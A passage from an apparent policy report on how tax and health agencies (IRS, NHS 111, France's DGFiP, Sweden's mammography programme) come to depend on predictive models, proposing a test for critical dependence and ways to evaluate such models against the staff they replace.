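The Line Anomaly Recommender, which the IRS uses to find returns for new examiners to work on, has a different safeguard. The people who classify these returns don't see the scores, so they can't agree with a high score just because it is high. They presumably know that the software found something odd about each return, so their judgment isn't entirely independent. But hiding the scores takes almost no effort, and other agencies could do the same.

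### Named examples and gaps in the inventory

A public supplement from GAO (2026) describes 57 IRS uses of AI, most of which have nothing to do with choosing whom to audit. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, names several of them. Taxpayer Notice Modernization rewrites tax language in plainer words, which an official checks before the letter goes out. The Internal Revenue Manual Research Aid is a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the agency's procedures.

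Tools like these can still affect the result of an audit. Suppose an examiner asks the chatbot whether the cleaner can deduct the cost of driving between customers, and the answer leaves out an exception. If the examiner doesn't look up the rule, the cleaner loses a deduction, and the audit file records only the examiner's decision.

Treasury's January 2026 inventory also includes a tool that generates artificial data to test tax-processing systems and simulate fraud, according to FedScoop. The tool doesn't process real returns, but if the simulated fraud resembles only old schemes, test results will overstate how well a fraud filter works, and managers may trust it too much.

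The public lists leave out a great deal. GAO counted 126 projects, and the IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research exempt from publication. FedScoop searched the IRS entries in Treasury's inventory for "collections" and "enforcement" and found nothing, but GAO found that the agency's criminal investigators were using several AI tools to gather online information for their cases. In June 2025, these tools weren't in the IRS's internal inventory either. ID.me's AI was also missing from that inventory until GAO raised the matter, and officials responsible for the contract said they hadn't known the company was using any.

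DIF could also be missing because of how AI is defined. IRS managers told TIGTA that it isn't based on AI, although TIGTA classifies it as a model that learns from past results. The official definition has also changed, with government guidance requiring agencies to list all regression models, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. An overseer who starts from an AI inventory could therefore miss the formula behind nearly three in ten closed audits in a major division.

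A single entry can also cover several uses. GAO found that the IRS had built one model to choose returns for research audits, and that two other units now use it to choose returns likely to contain errors. The IRS had listed all three uses together, arguing that they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries, and it has the better argument, because a research sample needs plenty of honest returns while an audit programme should avoid them. Good results in one setting are therefore weak evidence of good results in the other.

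It is therefore safer to start with what happens to a taxpayer, such as a held refund, a letter or an audit, and work back to the software that led to it.

### Choosing what to rank by

Even with accurate predictions, an agency has to decide which returns to audit first. The order matters more when the agency has fewer auditors, as the IRS does after its recent staff losses. Suppose a model produces these estimates for three returns, where expected yield is the chance of an adjustment multiplied by its size.

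| Return | Chance of an adjustment | Size of adjustment | Hours needed | Expected yield | Expected yield per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | $3,000 | 5 | $1,800 | $360 |
| B | 20% | $60,000 | 80 | $12,000 | $150 |
| C | 50% | $8,000 | 10 | $4,000 | $400 |

The same predictions produce a different order depending on how the agency ranks them. Ranking by probability gives A, C, B; ranking by expected yield gives B, C, A; and ranking by expected yield per hour gives C, A, B.

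Suppose an office has 80 hours and plenty of returns of each kind. It could audit 16 returns like A, eight like C or one like B, and each choice is best on one reasonable measure. The eight like C would bring in the most revenue on average, $32,000, against $28,800 for the 16 like A and $12,000 for the one like B. Audits of returns like A would have the best success rate, since only 40% would find nothing. But 40% of 16 is six or seven people audited for no result, compared with four for C and at most one for B, so choosing B would bother the fewest people for nothing.

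The order can also depend on estimates that nobody has checked carefully. If B took 30 hours instead of 80, it would tie with C at $400 an hour. Complicated cases probably have the least reliable estimates, because auditors finish fewer of them and each one is different.

Ranking returns by yield per hour seems to suit an agency short of staff, but it has a serious drawback. If there are always enough returns like A and C to fill the day, nobody audits returns like B, and people who can afford complicated arrangements may work out that they are safe from audit. IRS policy partly accounts for this risk. Its main aim in selecting returns is to encourage voluntary compliance, and it calls for enough audits in every class of taxpayer as well as efficient use of staff. Selecting returns only to maximise yield per hour would meet just part of that policy.

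The IRS has already faced this conflict with a model it has been piloting to select individual returns for audit. TIGTA reports that the model would produce more tax per hour of examination but also a higher share of audits that end with no change. In February 2024, the IRS commissioner had told Congress that AI could reduce no-change audits. IRS managers hadn't decided whether to deploy the model, and more data won't settle that decision, just as it won't settle the choice of a threshold.

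Politicians can also limit the ranking directly. A former Treasury secretary told the IRS not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households earning less than $400,000. If the IRS deployed the selection model under that rule, it might have to skip some high-scoring returns from these households and audit richer households with lower scores. That could be a reasonable policy, but someone would have to write it into the software, where an overseer should be able to find it.

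The description of a system may omit this choice altogether. FindLaw, relaying a report in Wired, describes an IRS pilot of a platform from the data company Palantir, meant to identify the highest-value cases for audit. Depending on what "value" means, any of the three returns above could come first. The choice can also change which groups, including racial groups, auditors reach. An agency should therefore state its objective in a sentence that a legislator can understand, and record who approved it.

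### Britain, India, Israel and Australia

Other countries automate different steps in handling a tax return. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, has used a system called Connect since 2010. It links tax returns with information from sources such as banks, property records and online marketplaces, and looks for people whose declared income doesn't match the other information. For example, it might link three flats and a regular stream of payments to a landlord who reports no rent. Connect helps staff find cases, but an officer decides whether to open an enquiry. Computers can issue some routine documents, such as notices telling people to file a return, without an officer considering each one.

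India automates more of the early steps. Under its goods and services tax, a business subtracts the tax it paid on purchases from the tax it collected on sales, so one firm's invoice is evidence about another firm's return. Officials use analytics to look for networks of shell companies that trade false invoices. Much simpler software compares each firm's statement of sales with the return it uses to pay tax. If the payment falls short by more than a set margin, the tax portal sends a notice, and the firm has seven days to pay or explain.

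A firm that does neither can't file its next statement of sales. Its customers may then be unable to claim credit for the tax they paid on their purchases, and they will press the firm to fix the problem. These consequences are more automatic than those of most IRS risk scores, but an overseer who looked only at India's advanced analytics would miss them because no trained model is involved.

Israel has announced a move from scanning a small share of tax filings, reportedly 4%, to scanning all of them. This would not necessarily change the number of people audited by much. With a million filings, for example, staff who once looked at 40,000 would have a score for every one. If the software flagged 5%, they would have 50,000 cases, more than before, and would still need a way to choose among them. The main benefit would be the ability to select cases from all filings. The main risk is that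 one mistake in the software would affect the whole country's filings at once.

The Australian Taxation Office has stated that AI does not make its compliance decisions. Taxpayers can hold the agency to that statement, but it leaves open how officials choose their cases. An officer may decide every case she opens, but software may determine which cases she sees. The agency's online tax return also uses data analysis to prompt people before they submit if their deductions look high compared with those of similar taxpayers. Many will correct a mistake and avoid trouble later. Someone who lowers a valid claim because the prompt worried her will pay too much tax, although nobody has made a compliance decision about her.

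## Judging whether dependence has become critical

An overseer can judge whether dependence is critical by measuring how long staff could keep a function going without the model and how long a replacement would take. Most of the concepts needed already exist in business continuity, the practice of planning for the loss of something an organisation relies on.

A glossary in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* defines two terms from ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity. The "maximum tolerable period of disruption" is the time before the harm from an interrupted activity becomes unacceptable, and the "minimum business continuity objective" is the lowest acceptable level of service. British financial regulators use a similar idea, the impact tolerance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* defines it as the most disruption to a service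 that a bank or insurer can tolerate, measured by time and, where useful, by other quantities such as the number of interrupted transactions. Applying these ideas to triage and tax models is this report's own approach, not an established standard.

### A test in five steps

1. State the minimum service. This means what the public must still receive when the model is gone, for example that a caller with a suspected stroke gets an ambulance as fast as today. The Prudential Regulation Authority makes banks define a service by what someone outside the bank receives, so a working computer doesn't count as a working service.
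2. Set the tolerable interruption. Suppose the service falls below its minimum for an hour and work out who would come to harm, then try a day, a week and so on until the harm is unacceptable. Banks have to assume that a disruption will happen, whatever its cause or likelihood, and their limit must hold at the busiest times too.
3. Measure what staff could do without the model. Managers' guesses aren't enough. Staff should work through a sample of real cases without the model while someone counts how many they finish and how many they get wrong. It also matters how long they could keep going, since people can work overtime for a week but not for six months.
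4. Estimate the time to repair, replace or rebuild the model. A restart may take an hour, while a new supplier may take a year once the agency has bought, tested and learned to use the new system. The regulators' standard is a "severe but plausible" scenario, which for a model should include losing it for good.
5. Compare the results.

For the comparison, let H be how long staff can hold the minimum service without the model, R the time until a replacement works, and T the tolerable interruption. If H is at least as long as R, the dependence isn't critical. If H is shorter, the dependence is critical and the service spends R − H below its minimum. Comparing that gap with T shows whether the replacement would arrive before the harm became unacceptable. Here are three invented services:

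| Service | H | R | Time below minimum | T | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 days | 60 days | None | 2 days | Not critical |
| B | 10 days | 15 days | 5 days | 7 days | Critical, but the harm stays tolerable |
| C | 1 day | 120 days | 119 days | 2 days | Critical, and the harm becomes unacceptable |

ISO 22301 compares only R and T. BCMpedia's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)* quotes the 2012 edition's rule that the target recovery time must be shorter than the time it takes for the harm to become unacceptable. The test here adds H because trained staff can delay the harm. Managers can lengthen H by keeping staff in practice and shorten R by arranging a second supplier, but they can do little about T, which depends mostly on how fast people get ill or run out of money.

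The accuracy of the model appears nowhere in the table. Service C may have the best model of the three.

An overseer should also imagine a model that keeps running but gives bad answers. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a bank can't trust its data. The same is true of a triage model that has started to miss heart attacks. Managers at service A could switch such a model off the same afternoon. Managers at service C would be tempted to leave it on because they have nothing to put in its place. This may well be a worse consequence of critical dependence than an outage, which everybody would notice.

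### NHS 111 without its question trees

NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26* sets targets that could serve as the minimum service: callers abandon no more than 3% of calls, the average wait for an answer is 20 seconds or less, and clinicians make at least 90% of call-backs on time. The document describes abandoned calls as an "unquantifiable clinical risk", because nobody finds out what the caller needed.

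But 111 misses some of these standards even when its software is working. According to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2026), callers abandoned 4.8% of calls in December 2025 and waited 84 seconds on average. In July 2026, a quieter month, NHS England still reported 4.6% and 80 seconds. If the official standards were the minimum, the service would fall below it in an ordinary summer, so the minimum has to be lower. Perhaps it should be that every caller in immediate danger gets an ambulance as quickly as now, and that everyone else who may be seriously ill speaks to a clinician within two hours. The missed standards also suggest that the service has little spare capacity for a crisis.

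The tolerable interruption is probably a matter of hours. It depends partly on what callers would do if 111 were unavailable, which the *NHS 111 Patient Experience Survey for October 2025 to March 2026 inclusive* (2026) covers. A caller who would go to A&E is safer than one who would not seek care. Many would ring 999, but some ambulance services also use NHS Pathways to sort 999 calls, so a fault in the software could disrupt 111 and those 999 services on the same day.

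Suppose the question trees are unavailable and managers decide that a clinician must speak to every caller. In 2025/26, clinicians assessed about 21,500 calls a day, or 45% of triaged calls.

- Triaged calls per day = 21,500 ÷ 0.45 = about 47,800
- Increase in clinicians' calls = 47,800 ÷ 21,500 = about 2.2 times

The estimate of 47,800 is close to the 48,100 final dispositions a day that NHS England reports, so the arithmetic is probably sound. The 45% is more of a problem, because NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection* (2025) includes in it any triaged call in which the caller spoke to a clinician or a "Clinical Advisor", meaning a clinician who uses NHS Pathways. Some of the 21,500 calls therefore also depend on the software. Nurses can still judge urgency without it, but they may be slower or less consistent if they haven't done so for years.

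Clinicians' workload also depends on how long calls take. If they needed 20% longer per call because no handler had asked the opening questions, their workload would be about 2.7 times what it is now. If the extra calls were simple and took half as long as current ones, it would be 1.6 times. The increase would be larger in busy periods. In December 2025, 111 received 61,000 calls a day, 12% above the average for the year. If the same share were triaged, clinicians would take about 53,500 calls a day, or 2.5 times their average load.

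Managers could loosen the rule. If handlers with a printed checklist could identify every caller who needs an ambulance or a dentist, clinicians would have about 8,500 fewer calls a day. The remaining 39,300 would still be 1.8 times what they handle now. Even this estimate is optimistic, since jaw pain can be a symptom of a heart problem. To keep clinicians at their current 21,500 calls a day, handlers would have to settle 55% of all calls safely without the software, the same share that they settle with it.

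On these figures, H is close to zero for a service that needs a clinician on every call, and 111 is critically dependent on its question trees. It may be less dependent on any particular computer system. Because the rules are fixed, staff could in principle work from a copy on other machines or even on paper, though slowly. They could not work through a trained model on paper. If the rules turned out to be dangerous, clinicians would have to rewrite and test them, which could take months.

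A proper test would need better numbers than national averages. An overseer could start with the number of calls clinicians triage without NHS Pathways, which providers already report separately. The recent trend is mildly reassuring. In monthly figures from NHS England (2026), clinicians appear to have assessed 45.5% of calls in May and June 2026, up from 44.2% in June 2025.

### Refund screening and audit selection

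In tax, the same test gives different results for two models in the same agency, and can give different results for one model in February and in August.

The minimum service for refund screening is to stop most stolen refunds without making honest people wait too long. Hill (2025) reports for TIGTA, in *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service*, that the IRS stopped more than $2 billion in fraudulent refunds in the 2025 filing season. Spread evenly over a season of about eleven weeks, that is roughly $180 million a week. If the models failed in February, the IRS could either release refunds with weaker checks or hold them all. Weaker checks would lose some of that money, and probably more once thieves noticed. Most refunds already take up to three weeks, so holding them for a week might do little harm, but by the fourth or fifth week many families would be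 short of rent. The tolerable interruption is therefore a few weeks at most.

Replacement would probably take longer. The IRS took 12 months to begin processing some pandemic tax credits and 16 months for certain tax deferrals, because it lacked the programming and guidance. Those delays involved new kinds of claim rather than a lost model, so they are only a rough guide to how fast the agency can reprogram its systems. Even with a streamlined procedure, the IRS also needed 69 days on average to hire someone and get them started, and most of the filing season would be over by then. Unless older fixed rules could stop enough fraud, refund screening is critically dependent on its models from late January to April. In August, when far fewer refunds are due, the same staff might manage without the models for months.

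Hill also estimates that losing 18% of the staff who work on refund fraud could let through nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds the next season. That is 18% of $2 billion, so the estimate seems to assume that the amount of fraud stopped falls in proportion to the number of staff. The true relationship is unlikely to be exactly proportional, but TIGTA evidently doesn't think models can do this work alone.

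Tax agencies can go much longer without automated audit selection. Auditors already have open cases, many of which last for months, and the IRS generally has three years after filing to assess more tax. Without the models, experienced staff could choose returns using tips, unusual deductions and their knowledge of local businesses. Their choices would be worse on average and the audit yield would fall, but nobody would die or miss a rent payment. T is perhaps a year and H may be longer, so the dependence isn't critical today.

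Dependence on predictive tax analytics could become critical without anyone noticing, because a tax administration can tolerate a long interruption, which hides the loss of skill. The 14 people whom the IRS moved from reading returns to carrying out audits could presumably return to their old work next month. In ten years they may have retired, and their successors may never have selected a return for audit without the software. A triage service that lost its nurses would find out on the first bad night, but a tax administration that lost the staff who can select returns might find out only when revenue fell two or three years later.

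### Signs that a line has been crossed

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to review their list of important services at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. The same schedule would be sensible for this test. Between tests, an overseer can watch for changes that shorten H or lengthen R.

The most direct sign is the removal of jobs held by people who could do the work without the system. Total headcount can hide this, since a service that replaces ten nurses with ten call handlers still has ten staff. The overseer should ask how many people on the current shift could triage cases without the model, and when they last did so.

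Sometimes an agency keeps its staff but closes the manual route. It might stop taking phone requests, withdraw a paper form, or remove the screen where a nurse could enter her own triage decision. Cases then can't reach the people who could handle them, and reopening the route takes time even if the staff need no retraining.

Budgets can make a model hard to withdraw while it's still on trial. Once a finance ministry has deducted the expected savings from an agency's budget, a manager who wants to switch the model off has to ask for new money. According to Hill, Treasury leaders expect AI to help make up for the IRS's staff cuts and to improve tax collection. This will become dependence if the IRS loses the posts before anyone has shown that the models can do the work. France has used a target for the share of audits that data analysis must select. Such a target can have a similar effect,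 because it gives offices a reason to stop choosing cases in other ways.

Reliance on one supplier mainly lengthens R. The NHS owns NHS Pathways, so it isn't exposed to a supplier raising the price or going bankrupt, but a bad update could still reach every 111 service at once. Having two suppliers helps less if both have built their products on the same language model.

The last sign is a lack of current data collected independently of the model. It is the easiest sign to miss because the agency's database keeps growing. If every recent audit began with the model's ranking, developers have no independent data to train or test a replacement on. The agency would first have to audit a random sample of returns, which could add an unplanned year to R.

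None of these signs is conclusive alone. An agency may remove posts it never needed, and many well-run services have one supplier. But if most of the signs are present, managers should assume the dependence is critical until a measurement shows otherwise.

### Can an institution correct itself without people?

An agency that can't work without a model will find it hard to overrule the model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole and AI far more capable than triage software, and part of that argument is about government departments.

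By one account, states serve people partly because of elections, and perhaps more because they have always needed people to pay taxes, fight and apply the law. An official can question or refuse an order, and can bend a rule that would produce an absurd result. The evidence offered that this need matters is that states living on oil revenue can listen less to their citizens, because they don't depend on them for taxes.

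Governments have good reasons to replace officials with AI, which can work all night, apply a policy consistently and cost less over time. Each replacement may improve the service, but it also removes someone who might notice a bad policy and object. Outsiders struggle to review decisions they can't follow without using more AI. Employers and workers may also stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to take it over, so the skill can disappear before the machine is ready. Elections and oversight boards continue, but they have less and less influence over what the government does.

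Kulveit and colleagues argue that the courts and journalists who could expose a failing agency are subject to the same incentives as the agency. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares the argument that other institutions would step in to a shell game, in which people move the problem from one institution to the next and overlook that all of them are coming to rely less on humans. A health inspectorate that had dismissed its own clinicians and used a language model to read the triage logs would be a poor check on a triage model.

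Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own institutions. Triage and audit selection provide little support for this. The argument rests on incentives and historical comparison rather than measurements of agencies that have automated, and tax administrations still depend on taxpayers. However, an institution gets harder to correct as it loses the people who can do its work. This narrower claim applies to both sectors now and does not require advanced AI.

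Not all dependence on software is dangerous, but the risk is greater when the software replaces expert judgment. No tax administration could send out 90 million refunds by hand, and few people regard that as a loss of human control. A clerk with a calculator can show that a refund is $100 too small, but only someone who knows how to judge urgency can show that a caller with stomach pain should have had an ambulance. If the people with that knowledge leave, the agency can no longer check the software or do the work without it. This is true whether or not the software is AI. NHS Pathways is ordinary software in most respects, and it still replaces part of a nurse's judgment.

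A harder objection is that refusing a better system means more deaths and less revenue. If staff working unaided miss 500 of 5,000 emergencies a year and a new tool would miss 250, refusing the tool means 250 more missed emergencies a year. Even if the service dismissed all its trained staff and then missed half of all emergencies whenever the tool was down, patients would be worse off than without the tool only if it was down for more than about 40 days a year.

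Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They write that limits on AI will often mean giving up something valuable, and that the more people have to give up, the harder they will try to evade the limits. So they expect such limits to work mostly as stopgaps.

The objection is right about refusal, but it doesn't justify letting the staff go. If they stay, an outage would return the service to a rate of 500 missed emergencies a year, rather than 2,500, while it lasted. They also protect against a slow decline in the tool's accuracy, which could do more damage than an outage. If drift raised the tool's misses to 1,000 a year and nobody could tell, each such year would cancel two years of its benefit. The sensible comparison is between adopting the tool with enough trained staff to check and replace it and adopting it without them. Staff cost money that could pay for other care, so beyond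 some number, which is very unlikely to be zero, keeping more of them would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

In *Also very rough response*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic goes further and says it would be bad not to hand control to AI that was more competent than officials and well aligned, meaning it reliably did what people wanted. A defender of the original paper asks whom the AI would be aligned to. This question has practical importance in tax, where a refund filter could do exactly what a finance ministry wants and still treat honest taxpayers badly. As an example of formal authority without power, the defender mentions Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say in it. Another participant objects that kings lost their powers through revolts and executions, not through gradual change that went unnoticed.

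Others also doubt that the drift would go unopposed. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that accounts of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens it but omit the people who would organise against it. Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), asks when humans were ever in control and expects checks and balances to last. Recent events partly support them. GAO's criticism led the IRS to review partnerships its model had passed over, and a newsletter's complaints led a regulator to question NHS England's claims about its triage pilot. But those corrections depended on people outside the agencies who had the time and skill to examine the evidence.

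AI might also make such people more effective. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that courts, legislators and the public could use it to search large records for the assumptions behind an agency's decision, at far less cost than today. That could make a triage or tax model easier to challenge than the habits of a thousand nurses or inspectors, who rarely record why they chose one case over another. But AI used this way would not help an agency act on the challenge. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI while the government was cutting its expert staff. If a court found one of those systems unlawful, the agency would still need people who could do the work while it built another.

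## Testing whether the model does better than what it replaced

The case for accepting some dependence assumed that a tool would miss 250 emergencies a year and unaided staff would miss 500. An agency can know figures like these only by measuring the tool and the staff on comparable cases. Sweden has done this for breast screening. The US and French tax administrations have done much less, although both already use their models widely.

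### How to run the comparison

The agency first has to choose a comparator, the practice that the model must beat. This should be whatever the agency would otherwise do with the same money. A triage tool should be compared with the nurses a service can afford, including their mistakes, not with a panel of consultants who have an hour for each case. A cheap alternative, such as ten fixed rules, is also worth testing. If the model catches 95% of emergencies, the nurses 90% and the rules 94%, the service might sensibly choose the rules, which staff could still apply on paper during an outage.

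The next step is shadow running, in which the model scores live cases while staff work as before and don't see the scores. Cases where the model and staff agree can't favour either, so investigators can concentrate on the disagreements. Suppose a tool shadows nurses on 10,000 calls and disagrees with them on 800. It rated 600 of these as urgent when the nurse did not, and hospital records show that 15 were emergencies. It rated the other 200 as non-urgent when the nurse called them urgent, and six were emergencies. The tool would have caught nine more emergencies than the nurses and sent 391 more people to urgent care needlessly, or about 43 for each extra emergency.

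A clinician should review the most alarming disagreements immediately, because a suspected heart attack shouldn't be ignored for the sake of a clean experiment. This makes the nurses' results look slightly better than they were, but that bias is acceptable.

Shadow running can't show how staff will respond to the model's advice. They may accept its mistakes or ignore it when it's right. Shadow running also works less well in tax, because the administration learns nothing about the returns that only the model picked unless it audits some of them too.

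The next step is a staged rollout with a control group. The agency draws lots to decide which offices or GP practices get the model first, and the rest carry on as before until their turn. NHS England already plans to give its app's triage tool to 200,000 patients before everyone else, so drawing lots for the order would add little cost. The trial needs many practices because patients at one practice resemble each other and share the same staff. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per practice and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 practices, 1,000 requests from each and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so 20,000 requests provide as much information as about 1,800 independent ones.

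Managers should write down the measures and the stopping rules before the first results arrive, because by then some of them will have promised savings to a finance ministry and will find it easy to explain away bad news. The measures should include the model's possible harms as well as its hoped-for benefits. The stopping rules must also allow for repeated checks. If managers test each week's results separately and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. They might then stop a good tool or, more likely, learn to ignore the alarms.

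### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's public screening programme. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software did a kind of triage by scoring each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

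Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the software reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and gives the numbers of cancers found. The other figures below come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

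| Measure | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers had good reason to make them the main measure. Software can find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman, but finding those wouldn't reduce the number that appear between screenings.

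The researchers also decided in advance that the software would pass if the trial could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The software passed narrowly, since 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20. If both groups had had about 88 interval cancers, the top of the confidence interval would have been roughly 1.34 and the software would have failed. The trial is therefore good evidence that using the software isn't much worse than having a second reader for every woman. It doesn't establish that the software prevents interval cancers, because the 12% fall could easily be chance.

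The 20% was a choice about how much harm to accept, and a different number could also have been reasonable. It corresponds to about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it's harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Without the software, that is 5.0/(5.0 + 1.76), or 74%. If the software had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, some of which may have been harmless. The expert panel thinks most of the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel is probably right, though small tumours are also the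 most likely to be harmless.

The researchers checked for harm before the study ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with the software and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A triage service could plan a similar check for the first few months of a rollout.

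### Why a lower workload isn't evidence of safety

The 44% fall in workload is the result most likely to interest a finance ministry, but on its own it is not evidence of safety. Each woman normally gets two readings, so giving 88% of women only one removes 44% of all readings. Choosing those women by lottery would have saved the same amount of work, but women with cancer would have lost their second reader as often as anyone else. The cancer figures are therefore the only evidence of whether the software did better than a lottery would have.

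For the same reason, the shorter phone queue at the Sussex practice that piloted the NHS App's triage tool isn't evidence of safety.

The trial also did not test whether software could replace both radiologists, since at least one read every examination. If a health service used the result to employ 44% fewer radiologists, it might struggle to bring back the second reader when the software failed.

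Suppliers also change their products. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of a mammography model, evidently the one in the Swedish trial, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore made the software better at flagging cancers that radiologists already found, but not those they missed.

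This update looks harmless and perhaps helpful, but a new version can also change how many healthy women get a score of 10, and so change the radiologists' workload. Before accepting an update, a health service should run both versions in shadow on the same cases, and it should keep counting interval cancers afterwards.

### What a triage trial would need

Triage software is harder to test than mammography software because the patient supplies the information. In a randomised 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

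When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. These users often left out important details or didn't follow good advice.

The participants weren't ill, and companies have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to how a tool bought today would perform. The gap matters more. A supplier who tests a model on complete, tidy case descriptions hasn't tested how it works for a frightened person typing on a phone, so the service has to test the patient and the tool together.

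A trial with real patients would randomise GP practices and count the emergencies that the tool or the staff had rated non-urgent. It would have to be very large. If the true rate of missed emergencies is 250 per million users with or without the tool, a trial with an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase, the limit the Swedish researchers used, would need about 470 missed emergencies in each group, or 1.9 million users. Randomising practices instead of individual patients would raise these numbers further.

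Practices in England receive 83 million online requests a year, so a national rollout could supply enough patients for such a trial. Until then, smaller studies such as the Sussex comparison with GPs' decisions can still detect a tool that is far worse than staff.

### Tests before and after deployment at the IRS

The IRS tested its audit models before using them, some more carefully than others. TIGTA reports that the IRS ran a controlled pilot comparing manual classification with the model that suggests items to examine on individual returns. The IRS tested the corporate model, the Line Anomaly Recommender, on past audit results but didn't run a randomised trial, which its own staff called the highest standard. It also tested the large partnership model, but without a pilot.

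The IRS largely stopped measuring its models' performance after deploying them. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS had no sufficient process for showing whether its models did better than earlier methods or achieved their aims. The division in charge of the corporate model had no specific data on how the resulting audits turned out. It could have compared them with audits chosen by the previous scoring system between 2015 and 2018, nearly half of which ended with no change, according to an earlier TIGTA audit. To make that comparison, the IRS would only have to label the audits that the new model chose and count how many ended with no change.

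The IRS's estimate of the extra tax from automating classification counts only the tax from audits that the reassigned staff could carry out. Like the radiologists' saved time, it doesn't show whether the model does the task better than the staff did. If the model suggested worse items than they used to, every audit that relied on it might bring in less tax, and the estimate would stay the same.

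How long audits take is a more excusable problem. Corporate audits that closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average, and large partnership audits can take several years. The IRS builds a new partnership model every year, so it may have replaced a model twice before it knows whether the first one worked well.

TIGTA suggests checking which of the model's items examiners pursue, which items they add themselves, and which of the two produce more tax. If examiners keep dropping the model's suggestions, the model probably needs attention well before the last audit closes. The IRS agreed to draw up plans for measuring and monitoring its models, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. TIGTA lists its recommendations as open on the federal oversight website.

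Tests on past audits cover only the returns that auditors chose. Marco Battaglini and co-authors addressed this problem in a study of Italian sole traders. They estimated that replacing the least productive 10% of audits with the same number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. But this figure relies on an estimate of what auditors would have found in returns they never opened. The natural next step would be for a tax administration to let such a model choose a tenth of one year's audits and compare the results with the rest.

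### How France came to rely on data mining

France greatly expanded its use of data mining before measuring whether it was worthwhile. Its tax administration, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), began cross-matching data in bulk in 2016. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, gives an estimated cost of €34.5 million for the targeting project, known as CFVR, from the French for "targeting fraud and making use of queries".

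*La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025), a report by the national Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes), describes the method. A central team of 30 people looks for differences between what taxpayers declare and what the administration knows or can estimate. For example, it can compare the declared price of a house with the price a model predicts from its location, floor area and number of rooms. Every three months, the team sends local offices lists of cases with a particular anomaly. Local staff remove the cases they can explain and decide which of the others to audit.

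The DGFiP set a target of choosing 50% of audits from these lists, partly because auditors were reluctant to use them. Feld (2026) reports in *Rapport d'information sur les moyens de la direction générale des finances publiques*, written for parliament's finance committee, that the share rose from 13.9% in 2018 to 57.3% in 2025 for businesses, and from 40.3% in 2023 to 63.1% in 2025 for individuals. The DGFiP told the Court that it now regards 50% as more of a ceiling, because overusing the lists could lead staff to neglect other information. It later told Feld that the figure was an indicator and no longer a target. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the shares, and trade unions told Feld that managers in many offices still press staff to use data mining.

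Meanwhile, the number of DGFiP staff working on tax audits fell by 19% between 2015 and 2024. The DGFiP says that creating the central team freed 500 posts for other work. In 2023 the government promised 1,500 new posts to fight fraud by 2027. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government counts 780 added between 2023 and 2025, whereas Feld counts 42 since the end of 2022. The two may be counting different things, such as posts created and the change in the total, but an overseer judging dependence would need to know which is right.

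### Does data mining bring in less?

In 2023, data mining produced 44% of audits but only 13.8% of the tax and penalties, or €2.1 billion. From these shares, anyone can work out the relative yield of an audit:

- data mining: 13.8 ÷ 44 = 0.31
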